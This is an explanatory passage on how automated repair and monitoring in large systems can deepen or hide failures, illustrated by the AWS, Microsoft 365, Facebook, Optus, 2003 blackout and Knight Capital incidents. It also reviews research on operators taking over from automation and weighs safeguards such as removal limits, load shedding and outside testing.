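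The AWS outage of October 2025 went through a similar phase after engineers had repaired the DNS fault that started it. In EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, management software holds a lease on each physical server. The lease is a temporary record that the software manages that server, and the software must check in with the server every few minutes to keep it. These checks needed DynamoDB, so leases across the region gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual machines already running carried on, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

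When DynamoDB came back at 2:25 am, the management software began renewing the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. AWS describes this as "congestive collapse". It also fits the term metastable, which AWS doesn't use, because the overload had clearly continued after its cause was gone.

For example, suppose a manager can set up 100 leases a minute and each request expires after five minutes. The manager can handle 500 requests that arrive together, but if 2,000 arrive, the last 1,500 expire. Unless the software discards the expired requests, the manager spends the next 15 minutes on them. Meanwhile, their replacements expire in the queue, so the manager stays busy but sets up no more leases.

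The engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, at 4:14 am they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the managers, which emptied the queues. EC2 had all its leases back by 5:28 am. In the invented example, the same fix would be to clear the queue and admit at most 500 requests at a time, which would finish the remaining 1,500 in 15 minutes.

### When the health checks are wrong

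Restoring the leases created new work for another part of EC2, the one that sends network settings to each new virtual machine. It had a large backlog from the night. By 6:21 am it was sending the settings late, so new machines were starting without working network connections.

The software that checks AWS's network load balancers put some of these new machines into service before their settings had arrived. Checks then failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy, and the same checks passed a little later. The software removed equipment from service after each failure and put it back after each success, so capacity kept dropping and recovering.

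This switching overloaded the checking software. Its checks ran late, and the delays triggered automatic failover, which removed a load balancer's capacity in an entire group of data centres from service. Suppose an application has equal capacity in three such groups and uses 70% of the total. Losing one group leaves about 67%, which is not enough. AWS does not report how much capacity its automation removed, but says some customers had connection errors because the remaining capacity could not carry their load.

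The failed checks also led software to shut down machines belonging to Lambda, the AWS service for running small programs, while EC2 was still having trouble starting new ones. The repair removed working capacity before a replacement was available. A safer sequence would start the new machine, confirm that customers can reach it, and only then shut down the old one.

AWS's monitoring detected the check failures at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned the healthy equipment to service and resolved the connection errors, although nobody had repaired any load balancers. The engineers left failover off until 2:09 pm, after EC2 had recovered, so for four and a half hours a load balancer that really broke would not have been replaced automatically.

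### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

At AWS, the checks wrongly marked healthy equipment as faulty. In the Microsoft 365 outage a year later, the servers appear to have actually failed, and automation spread the failure by sending their work elsewhere.

The outage began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026 and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. It most affected Exchange Online, the service behind Outlook email for organisations. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations and that some staff went back to paper records.

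Accounts of the cause changed over the following week. Hindustan Times' *Failed health check, elevated load, server restart*, written during the outage, relied on Microsoft's statements that servers were failing automated health checks. Kelly's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice-president, then named three main factors. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) quotes his explanation at length. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) followed on 20 November. It replaced the preliminary version, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* gives more of the report's detail.

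| | During the outage | Preliminary explanation | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why servers stopped | An overwhelmed process made them fail health checks | A hidden defect in a change from July | The same defect, in how Windows handled incoming connections |
| Why about 14% of capacity was missing | Not mentioned | An unrelated incident the day before | Routine installation of a new version |
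| Why Teams traffic moved | Not mentioned | A routine transfer | Automatic failover after a routing fault in the eastern United States |
| What "more than 80%" of servers refers to | Not mentioned | The affected gateway servers | Gateway servers in North America |

The final report is probably the most accurate, because Microsoft had more time to investigate, but it is still the company's own account. The differences between the accounts affect what an auditor would ask about the 14%. An installation removed that capacity, so the question is whether the company should take so much out of service at once. If an earlier incident had removed it, the question would be why nobody had restored it.

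The defect affected gateway servers, which receive customers' connections and pass them to services such as email. Under heavy load, tasks on a server competed for the same lock until they used up its processor time and memory. This was more likely on newer machines with more processor cores. The company's load tests missed the defect because they used less powerful hardware and a different mix of traffic, and the change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

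At 1:07 UTC on 12 November, failover software moved Teams, the chat and meeting service, to gateways shared with Exchange Online. This repair worked, and nothing else failed for about 15 hours, but it used up spare capacity that the gateways needed later. Because 14% of the gateways were missing, each remaining one was already carrying about 16% more load than usual (1/0.86 is about 1.16), and Teams traffic added to that. When North American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to freeze. Traffic-management software redirected their connections to the remaining servers, which then froze as well. Once North America ran out of capacity, the software sent the traffic to other regions.

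Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but a separate, unspecified issue stopped them from doing so, according to Microsoft's statement quoted by ABP Live. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company's engineers also took until 19:20 UTC to establish that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. Both problems raise the load on each working server, so they look the same from any single server. A chart showing total demand and the number of working servers would distinguish them.

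Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could move to a separate set of gateways, but Exchange Online was too large to move. Engineers had to take each of its gateway servers out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and return it to service. They did this in groups because waiting traffic would overwhelm any server that came back alone. The first correction took effect on part of the capacity at 7:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began. Microsoft admitted that its automated recovery "processes were not designed to restore service from this broad unresponsive state".

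### Judging the safeguards

A removal limit keeps most of the capacity in service when a check is wrong. After its outage, AWS promised to cap how much capacity a single load balancer can remove during failover. Such a limit also keeps some broken servers in service.

A second safeguard is to ignore health checks when most of them fail at once, because a faulty check is more likely than that many broken servers. A third is load shedding, or turning away requests the system can't handle. The table compares the safeguards for the shop when four of its ten servers fail their checks and customers send 800 requests a second. It assumes that broken servers return errors, that failed requests are not retried, and that a server can run at exactly its capacity.

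| Response | Requests served a second if the four servers are healthy | Requests served a second if they are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all four | Close to none, as the other six fail in turn | Close to none, as the other six fail in turn |
| Remove all four and turn away the excess | 600 | 600 |
| Remove two and then stop | 800 | 600 |
| Ignore the checks and remove none | 800 | 480 |

The removal limit does at least as well as every alternative here, and it doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. Ignoring the checks loses 120 requests a second if the servers are really broken, but this is still much better than removing all four. The ranking changes if a broken server does something worse than return errors. For example, a server that charges customers twice should be removed immediately, even if the shop then has to turn people away.

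Retries would also overload the working servers when there is a removal limit. If two broken servers stay in service, they fail 200 requests a second. Retrying each failed request once would raise the load to 1,000 a second across eight servers, or 125 each, and the six working ones would start to fail. The shop therefore needs both a removal limit and load shedding. At Microsoft 365, a removal limit alone would have helped little, because the frozen servers could not have served anyone even if they had stayed on the list.

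Owners also have to apply one limit to all unavailable capacity, whatever the cause. Suppose the shop's health check is allowed to remove two servers, and its installation program is allowed to take out one to update it. Together they can remove three, even though each stays within its own limit. In the Microsoft 365 outage, routine work had taken 14% of the gateways out of service, which the company considered harmless by itself. A reviewer should ask for one total that includes maintenance, failed equipment and capacity lent to another service.

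Load shedding means turning some users away, and it is better to decide beforehand which ones. When AWS was short of Lambda capacity, it delayed work that could wait so that requests needing an immediate answer could go through. The shop might let customers who are already paying finish their orders and ask new visitors to return later. AWS also plans to limit incoming work in EC2 based on the length of the queue, and this limit should take effect sooner than a person could act. If the shop set such a limit too low, it would turn away customers it could have served.

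Programs put less load on a failing service if they wait longer before each retry. A program that retries every second sends about 60 retries in the first minute of an outage. If it starts with a one-second wait and doubles the wait each time, it sends five. Adding a small random amount to each wait prevents thousands of programs from retrying at the same moment. Longer waits slow recovery, because a program that has just begun a 32-second wait won't try again until the wait ends, even if the service has returned. Owners can enforce these delays only in their own software, not on a customer who keeps pressing the refresh button.

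Retrying for too short a time causes a different loss, because messages expire before they are delivered. Exchange Online normally keeps trying to deliver a delayed message for 24 hours, about as long as the outage lasted. Microsoft extended the limit to 48 hours and reported that it had permanently lost no business messages, though some messages to inactive consumer mailboxes expired.

Dividing a system into separate groups can contain a cascade, as long as automation can't send overflow from one group to another. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft intends to make its failure zones smaller and partition its gateways. The drawback is that groups can't share spare capacity. If the shop split its ten servers into two groups of five, each handling 400 requests a second, each group could spare only one server. Losing two from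 the same group would overload it, while the undivided shop could have coped. But a failure that would have closed the whole undivided shop would close only half of the divided one.

Rehearsing recovery from a full stop takes more work than the other safeguards. After DynamoDB came back, AWS took an hour and 49 minutes to start the remedy that worked, and then another 74 minutes to restore the leases. A tested procedure might have saved much of the first period. AWS now plans to test this recovery regularly. The tests will have to be large, because the collapse happened only when a great many servers needed leases at once. Microsoft's load tests missed its defect partly because the test machines were too small.

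Rehearsing an outage on the live system risks causing a real one, and a full-scale copy of the system is expensive. A company can rehearse on one group of servers at a time if the groups are really separate. It can also scale down the whole test, for instance by using a tenth of the servers and a manager with a tenth of its usual capacity, although this would miss faults that depend on the hardware.

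Targets for recovery speed should also be checked against how long repairs take. After the outage, Microsoft set a goal of resolving future incidents worldwide within an hour. A server restart can take up to 30 minutes, according to Hindustan Times, and each gateway needed two restarts. Two restarts of that length would take the whole hour, so the company can meet its target only if it stops a cascade before most servers freeze or finds a repair that needs fewer restarts. 365Fanatic notes that some of the planned improvements run into 2027 and others have no date.

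A rehearsal for the shop would begin with every server off. The database has to start first because the web servers can do nothing without it. Microsoft similarly resolved in 2012 to restore the services that others depend on before the rest. The first web server to start must not receive all 800 requests a second, or it will fail before the next one is ready. The load balancer should admit about 90 requests a second for each working server and make the other customers wait. Engineers should time the whole process and repeat it whenever the number of servers or customers grows substantially.

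## Making hidden failures visible

A failure as large as the Microsoft 365 outage is easy to notice, but others stay hidden for hours or months because automatic repair conceals them, because the monitoring tests something other than what customers need, or because the monitoring itself has stopped. Sometimes a failure is obvious, but engineers can't reach the system because their tools depended on it.

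### Repairs that hide a fault

The shop's customers can browse as long as one of its three database copies works. Suppose each copy crashes once a day and restarts in 60 seconds, so it is down for one minute in 1,440. If the crashes are independent, all three copies are down together for (1/1,440)³ of the time, or about one second in 95 years. Now suppose a new fault makes each copy crash 30 times a day. Each is then down for 1/48 of the time, and all three are down together for (1/48)³ of the time, or about 0.8 seconds a day.

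| Time per day | One crash a day per copy | 30 crashes a day per copy |
|---|---|---|
| At least one copy down | 3 minutes | 88 minutes |
| At least two copies down | 0.1 seconds | 111 seconds |
| All three down | 0.00003 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

Few customers would notice 0.8 seconds a day with no working copy, and a monthly report would still show that browsing worked 99.999% of the time. But the shop is much less able to withstand another problem. If the database grows until a restart takes five minutes, the time with no working copy rises to 98 seconds a day. With one crash a day, the same slowdown would add less than a hundredth of a second.

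The crashes may well not be independent, because all three copies run the same software on the same data. For example, a customer's search might crash one copy, and the software might then send the same search to the next copy, which would crash too. If one crash in ten takes down all three copies together, the shop loses browsing for three minutes a day, over 200 times as long as if the crashes were independent. If every crash does, the shop loses browsing for 30 minutes a day. Engineers can look for a shared cause in the logs. If the crashes were independent, two or more copies would be down at the same time for just under two minutes a day, so a total of ten minutes would suggest that the copies are failing together.

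A successful automatic repair can hide a fault that is getting worse. Circuit breakers on power lines often restore power by themselves after a fault, because many faults, such as a lightning strike, last only a moment. On 14 August 2003, Ohio's Star-South Canton line touched an overgrown tree three times, and each time the breakers opened and closed again, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the official report by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. The line finally stayed off at 15:41, 74 minutes after the first contact.

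The neighbouring utility, AEP, noticed the first contact at its end of the line and phoned FirstEnergy, the utility at the other end. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm or log entry for the contact and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant.

### Gray failure

The shop's crashing database would also interrupt orders. Each time the copy that accepts changes crashes, nobody can buy anything for the half minute the software takes to promote another copy. Thirty crashes a day would stop sales for 15 minutes, and a monitor that only loads a page would not detect these interruptions.

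Peng Huang and colleagues (2017) named this kind of problem in *Gray Failure*, a paper based on experience with Microsoft's cloud. In a gray failure, a fault affects a system's users, but the system's failure detector doesn't detect it. The faulty component is still running, but it might be slow, lose some of the data passing through it, or fail at one type of request.

In one of their cases, an Azure storage server was short of capacity, but a bug hid this from the software that assigned work to servers. The software kept sending data until the server crashed. Restarting the server did not add capacity, so it kept crashing until the software removed it. The remaining servers took on its work, ran short of capacity and began to fail too. The software had responded to the crashes, which it could detect, but not to the shortage that caused them.

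A load balancer that favours the least busy server can make a gray failure worse. If one of the shop's servers passes its health check but returns an error for every order, it finishes handling each order almost immediately, so it looks idle and receives more than its tenth of the orders.

Huang and his co-authors observed that redundant network switches help when one switch stops completely, but each extra switch is another that can silently lose data. The risk is greatest for requests that need many machines. If a search needs answers from 50 machines and each has an independent 1% chance of being slow, about 39% of searches will be slow (1 − 0.99^50).

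Components that use a faulty machine often have evidence of the fault that the machine's monitor lacks. In 2018, Huang and colleagues built Panorama, a program that collects this evidence from the errors and delays that components record when they interact. When the researchers reproduced 15 gray failures from real systems, Panorama detected all of them within seven seconds, while existing detectors found only one within five minutes. The researchers both built Panorama and chose the failures, so its success rate could be lower elsewhere.

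### A control room without alarms

FirstEnergy had no record of the tree contact because a race condition had stalled its alarm software shortly after 14:14. The control room received no more alarms. Engineers can set up an alarm system to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning. The rest of the control system still collected accurate measurements, and the operators could have found the problems by searching through many screens. They had no reason to do so, because they took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine.

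Automatic repair did not help, because when the server running the alarm software failed at 14:41, all its programs moved to a backup with the alarm program still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Both servers sent automatic messages to FirstEnergy's technicians, who did not tell the control room. The technicians restarted the first server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every expected program running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. The alarms were still frozen, which the technicians learned when an operator told them at 15:42.

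The operators had other clues. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid measurement, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the flat lines. Callers from neighbouring organisations described problems that did not match the operators' screens.

Three major power lines, including Star-South Canton, failed after touching trees between 15:05 and 15:41. An overloaded fourth line switched off just before 16:06, and within seven minutes the blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada, cutting power to tens of millions of people. The investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented this spread.

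Another monitor was software that MISO, the organisation coordinating the region's grid, used to estimate the grid's condition every five minutes. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to correct an error, forgot to switch them back on, and went to lunch. That mistake and a second data error kept the software from working properly between 12:15 and 16:04.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the grid reliability organisation NERC, attributed the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, and rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. This fits the evidence on visibility, since people had chosen to run a control room that depended on alarms without a way to tell when the alarms had stopped working. But an investigator still needs the technical details to know which decision to change.

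### Facebook locked out of its own network

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours. Santosh Janardhan, a Facebook vice-president, explained the next day that during routine maintenance, engineers had issued a command to measure the capacity of the backbone, the network connecting the company's data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. A checking program should have blocked the command but had a bug.

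An automatic safeguard then cut Facebook off from the internet. Facebook's DNS servers used the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce their addresses to other networks, so that those networks could route traffic to them. If a DNS server lost contact with the data centres, it withdrew its announcements, on the assumption that its own connection was faulty. This works well when one server has a problem, but when the backbone went down, every DNS server withdrew its announcements at once, even though the servers were still running.

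Facebook's engineers knew about the failure but couldn't reach the equipment remotely to repair it. Their normal connection to the data centres was down, and so was the separate network meant for emergencies. The loss of DNS had also disabled many of their internal tools. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down.

Outsiders could follow part of the failure more easily because BGP announcements are public. Gregory (2023) reproduces a chart of Facebook's announcements from that day in an article prompted by a later outage at Optus, an Australian telephone company. The Optus outage, in November 2023, also involved automatic protection. When a surge of BGP announcements exceeded preset safety levels, Optus's routers disconnected themselves from the core of its network.

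### Emergency calls on the Optus network

Optus had another serious failure on 18 September 2025, this time affecting calls to Triple Zero, Australia's emergency number. Its contractor Nokia was preparing to upgrade a firewall, a device that filters network traffic, and isolated the equipment without first diverting the emergency calls that passed through it. Over the next 14 hours, 455 of the 605 people who tried to call Triple Zero through the affected equipment could not connect. Information Age's *Behind the scenes of the Optus Triple Zero outage* links the outage to four deaths, while Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* gives two.

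Automatic repair moved ordinary calls to other equipment after a brief failure, so a customer could still call a friend on a phone that could not reach an ambulance. Emergency calls had a different fallback, in which the phone itself should switch to another company's network if its own does not respond. Only 66 callers got through that way, and another 84 got through by a different route within Optus.

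An earlier repair may have contributed to the low number. Some Google phones had trouble retrying after a failed call, so Optus had shortened its limit on how long the network kept trying to connect an emergency call, from 600 seconds to ten. Other Australian networks wait between 150 and 600 seconds. The independent review of the outage identified the shorter limit as the only significant difference between Optus's network and the others, and TelSoc's *News and Events* reports that it appears to have made switching less likely.

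Optus chief executive Stephen Rue admitted in Information Age's *Deadly wrong* that the company learned of the failure from the South Australian Ambulance Service. The first call had failed at 12:18 am. Optus's timeline puts the warning at 1:15 pm, and the review puts it at 1:31 pm. Engineers then tested emergency calls, declared a major incident at 1:51 pm, and confirmed that calls worked again at 2:34 pm. By either account, about 90% of the outage had passed before the company knew emergency calls were failing.

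Optus had received warnings much earlier. Engineers at both Nokia and Optus opened incident tickets within about half an hour of the start. Nokia attributed its alert to the planned work, and Optus asked whether the two were connected but did not investigate further. From 10:13 am, at least five customers told an Optus call centre that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. The staff followed a script that asked about immediate danger, and they did not pass the reports on.

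Optus's charts also showed emergency calls as a single national total, which hid a failure in a few states. When Optus asked Nokia for a list of failed calls, Nokia found none, because the calls had never reached the part of the network that created the records. Optus first told the government that ten calls might have failed. By the evening it had found 100 affected customers, and soon afterwards it found another 524 who might have been affected.

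Telstra, which answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, noticed nothing unusual. According to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*, it answers about 32,000 calls a day, and the missing calls fell within normal variation. At that average, 455 calls are about 2.4% of the calls in 14 hours. Telstra correctly reported that all its systems had worked as intended, but the missing calls had never reached those systems.

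The review, commissioned by Optus's board and led by Kerry Schott, found at least ten mistakes by Optus and Nokia, including missed planning meetings, a wrong procedure that passed three reviews, an unjustified "no impact" rating, and final checks that overlooked a rising rate of failed calls. Rue called the outage "totally personnel failure" and said it was not a failure of design or controls. His account is hard to reconcile with the national total and the call centre script, which would have hidden the failure from careful staff too.

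Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on the review, criticises it for listing errors without explaining why each decision made sense at the time. For instance, the review does not explain why Nokia chose a procedure from 2022. The post goes too far in claiming that none of the ten mistakes involved breaking a process, because engineers missed a planning meeting they were required to attend. But its main point is sound, because an instruction to take alerts seriously won't achieve much if most alerts during planned work are harmless.

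The outage is still having legal and political consequences. The communications regulator, ACMA (2026), has taken Optus Mobile to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its duties to connect emergency calls. A Senate inquiry has called for a new national public provider to run Triple Zero, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* (2026).

### What to monitor

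These cases suggest five checks for the shop or any other self-healing system.

1. Count repairs as well as outages. The software should record every restart, failover and automatic reconnection, and the owners should compare the totals with the usual rate. If the shop's database copies normally crash three times a day between them, chance alone would produce ten or more crashes in a day only about once in two and a half years. An alarm set at ten would therefore rarely be false. After the new fault, with 90 crashes a day, it would go off in under three hours.

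2. Report the remaining spare capacity. The useful figure is how many more components can fail before customers notice, and the report should give its lowest value of the day as well as the average. Power grids have a similar rule, called N-1, that the grid must survive the loss of any one line or power station. FirstEnergy's grid no longer met this rule after the first of its three lines failed at 15:05. The company did not find out, because it had not run the analysis that tests for it.

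3. Test from outside the system. A test program should use the service as a customer would, from every region, and complete each important task. For the shop, it should place an order and check that the order arrives. It should also run on separate equipment, so that it doesn't fail along with the shop.

4. Raise an alarm when a monitor goes quiet. A regular signal that the monitoring program is running isn't enough, because FirstEnergy's alarm program was running while frozen. The engineers should instead create a harmless test fault every few minutes and check that the alarm reaches the operator's screen. With a test every five minutes and a warning after two missed alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have known by about 14:30, 35 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. A monitor that somebody has switched off for maintenance should switch itself back on after a set time,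 which would have dealt with the analyst's mistake at MISO.

5. Keep a separate route in. Engineers need a way to reach the equipment that does not use the system's own network, DNS or login service. Facebook had an emergency network, but it failed as well, so the owners should test theirs with the main network switched off. They should also test the addresses they would use to warn others. Optus's notices to the communications department went to a disused address, and the department learned of the outage from the regulator the next afternoon, according to InDaily Queensland's *Baffling reason Optus outage warning was missed* (2025). Optus also mistyped an address when it emailed Telstra.

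Outside testing is harder for an emergency number, because test calls take up operators' time and Australian rules require telephone companies to minimise calls that aren't genuine. One test an hour from each of the eight states and territories would add 192 calls a day for each mobile network, or 0.6% of Triple Zero's traffic. In the affected areas, about three calls in four failed, so two hourly tests through the same equipment would have had about a 94% chance of exposing the fault within about two hours, instead of almost 13. The companies could reduce the burden by having test calls answered automatically, but those tests would not check the final connection to a human operator.

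An attacker could also use a separate route into the system, so it needs its own strong login checks. Engineers have to practise these checks, or security measures may delay them when they try to repair the system, as happened at Facebook.

### Keeping alarms useful

More monitoring can produce more alarms than people can deal with. Two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion there in 1994. EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, later published guidance that an operator can probably cope with one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and up to ten in the first ten minutes after a serious disturbance. These limits come mainly from industrial plants, and an engineer woken at night by a software alert may cope with far fewer.

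Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. A test that runs every minute and wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 runs gives about 43 false alarms a month. If the service has one real failure a month, only one alarm in 44 is real, and engineers will probably begin to ignore them. Requiring three failed tests in a row before raising an alarm would almost eliminate false alarms with independent causes, but it would delay real alarms by two minutes. It would help less if the false alarms shared a cause, such as a poor connection at the testing site.

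Dividing a national total into 50 regional charts creates 50 times as many chances of a false alarm. The owners could keep the regional detail but wake an engineer only when, for example, at least half of the emergency calls in a region fail, and put smaller changes in a morning report. The threshold should depend on the harm as well as the number of failures, since ten failed emergency calls matter more than ten slow web pages.

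An alarm should also show what has failed and what the operator might do about it. In 2003, MISO's software raised alarms about equipment on FirstEnergy's grid, but its operators missed them. Each alarm identified a circuit breaker, so an operator had to look up which line it belonged to and often search again to find which part of the grid the line affected. Clicking on the alarm did not show this information. A single message naming the line and its consequences might have helped in a way that more of these alarms would not.

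Engineers expect alarms during planned work, so before starting, the team can list which alarms the work should cause and when each should stop, then investigate any others. At Optus, a short burst of failed calls could have been normal while traffic moved to other equipment, but a failure rate that kept rising could not have been. If the engineers silence an alarm for the work, the silence should end automatically, and someone who isn't doing the upgrade should check the first results afterwards.

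Owners can judge how well their alarms work by reviewing a month of them and counting how many led someone to act. They should also count how many of that month's real failures customers noticed first. If most alarms led to no action, the thresholds are probably too sensitive. If customers noticed most failures first, the alarms are monitoring the wrong things, and making the thresholds more sensitive will not fix that.

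## Keeping people able to step in

An alarm that reaches the right engineer is useful only if the engineer can still do something about the failure. The engineer needs skill, an understanding of what the system is doing at that moment, a working control, and enough time. Automation can reduce all four even while it makes failures rarer.

### The ironies of automation

The classic explanation comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators monitored automatic equipment from a control room.

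Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes designers who consider operators unreliable and want to replace them. They automate every task they can specify, so the operators keep the tasks nobody knew how to automate. Operators also have to watch the automation and take over if it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than routine manual control was, because something has usually gone wrong already and the operator has to take unusual actions. But skills fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, but after years of watching a screen may overshoot in both directions like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, and people who learn it only in a classroom may never properly understand it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on skills their staff had learned by running plants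 by hand, which the next generation would not have.

The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly can't do this, so they make their first decisions with very little information.

Careful watching would not solve the problem. Citing earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If designers chose a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them.

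Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice. Automation can still reduce the total time spent on repairs, even if operators become slower. Suppose a plant run by hand has 50 faults a year and its operators fix each in ten minutes, or 500 minutes in total. Automation then handles 48 of them, and the operators, now out of practice, take an hour to fix each of the other two. Each repair takes six times as long, but the total falls to 120 minutes. Drills that halved the repair time would save another hour.

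Many software engineers also differ from Bainbridge's operators because they regularly change the systems they look after, which keeps some of their knowledge fresh. But they may have no practice at the task the software has taken over, such as promoting a database copy by hand.

### Experiments on taking over

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested people on a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning, helped them and then failed. Those who were less aware of the situation took longer to decide after the failure. *User Centered Design (VII)* (2021), a Chinese review of research on aircraft cockpits, cites the experiment as evidence that partial automation can prevent the loss of awareness that full automation causes.

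In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested 30 people on a simulated control task with different amounts of automation. Participants recovered less well from a failure if the software had been carrying out the actions for them.

Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 such studies in 2014. According to *User Centered Design (VII)*, they found that more automation improved people's routine performance and reduced their workload, but also lowered their awareness and manual skill. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

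A larger recent experiment supports only part of this. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task in which they had to keep aircraft from passing too close to each other. For half the students, software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's altitude itself. Each student worked for 90 minutes and faced 30 conflicts, of which the software missed six.

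Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts the software had missed. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved, and students with the less automated version raised more false alarms. Students in both groups were less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload was above their own average, so giving a bored operator extra tasks may not help. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had found that students took over more slowly as their trust in the automation rose, but they did not find this again.

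The delay would probably be much longer in real systems. The software in the experiment failed about once every 15 minutes, which keeps people alert, while an engineer may wait years for a failover to go wrong. The students had also practised the task by hand for half an hour just beforehand. The experiment therefore tests attention, but not the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge feared most.

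### How often people have to intervene

Courtney Nash heads the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 public reports of software incidents. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), she searched it for terms such as "automation", "load balancer" and "self-healing" and found 459 reports. She analysed 189 of them, noting whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, helped to solve it or got in the way. People had to intervene in 75% of these 189 incidents.

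This figure does not measure whether automation does more good than harm, because companies rarely publish a report about a fault that software fixed unaided. If automation had also fixed 500 unreported faults at the same companies, people would have intervened in about 142 of 689 cases, or 21%. With 10,000 such repairs, the share would be 1.4%. The true share is unknown because nobody has counted the unreported repairs.

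The study does help owners plan for serious incidents. If automation is involved in a failure large enough for a public report, people will probably have to help resolve it, so owners shouldn't staff the night shift as if the software could always recover on its own.

### The time budget

People can prevent serious harm only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to serious harm

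An engineer may be able to respond in time to one fault but not another. The online shop's engineer needs about ten minutes to respond at night. If the software starts ten servers it doesn't need, a ten-minute delay adds little to the bill. If a faulty health check removes three of the ten servers on an ordinary afternoon, the rest can start failing their own checks within 35 seconds.

The time budget should allow for a slow response. Suppose serious harm begins after 20 minutes, and an engineer responds in 10 minutes on nine nights out of ten but takes 40 on the tenth. The average response time is 13 minutes, but the engineer is still too late one night in ten.

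Knight Capital, an American brokerage, failed this test on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's router, SMARS, split incoming orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so the switch still started it on the eighth server. Power Peg had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted the shares and didn't retest Power Peg, so it no longer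 stopped. SMARS made 4 million trades from 212 orders in about 45 minutes.

Knight had plenty of time to step in before the market opened at 9:30 am. Beginning at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". That left 89 minutes to notice the emails, compare the eight servers and take the faulty one out of service. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The wording may not have helped either, because "disabled" sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know that nothing should be trying to start Power Peg.

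Once the market opened, Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. The year before, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. If a loss of that size counts as serious harm, the staff had about 44 seconds to step in before it occurred. This is a rough estimate, because the losses did not build up evenly and depended on how Knight later got rid of the shares.

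At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. But that account held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. While they looked for the cause, SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

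The staff could have disconnected SMARS without knowing the cause. Knight had no procedure for this, and the SEC concluded that the technology staff needed clear guidance on when to do it. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited the total to about $50 million, far less than $460 million but still well over the $7.5 million.

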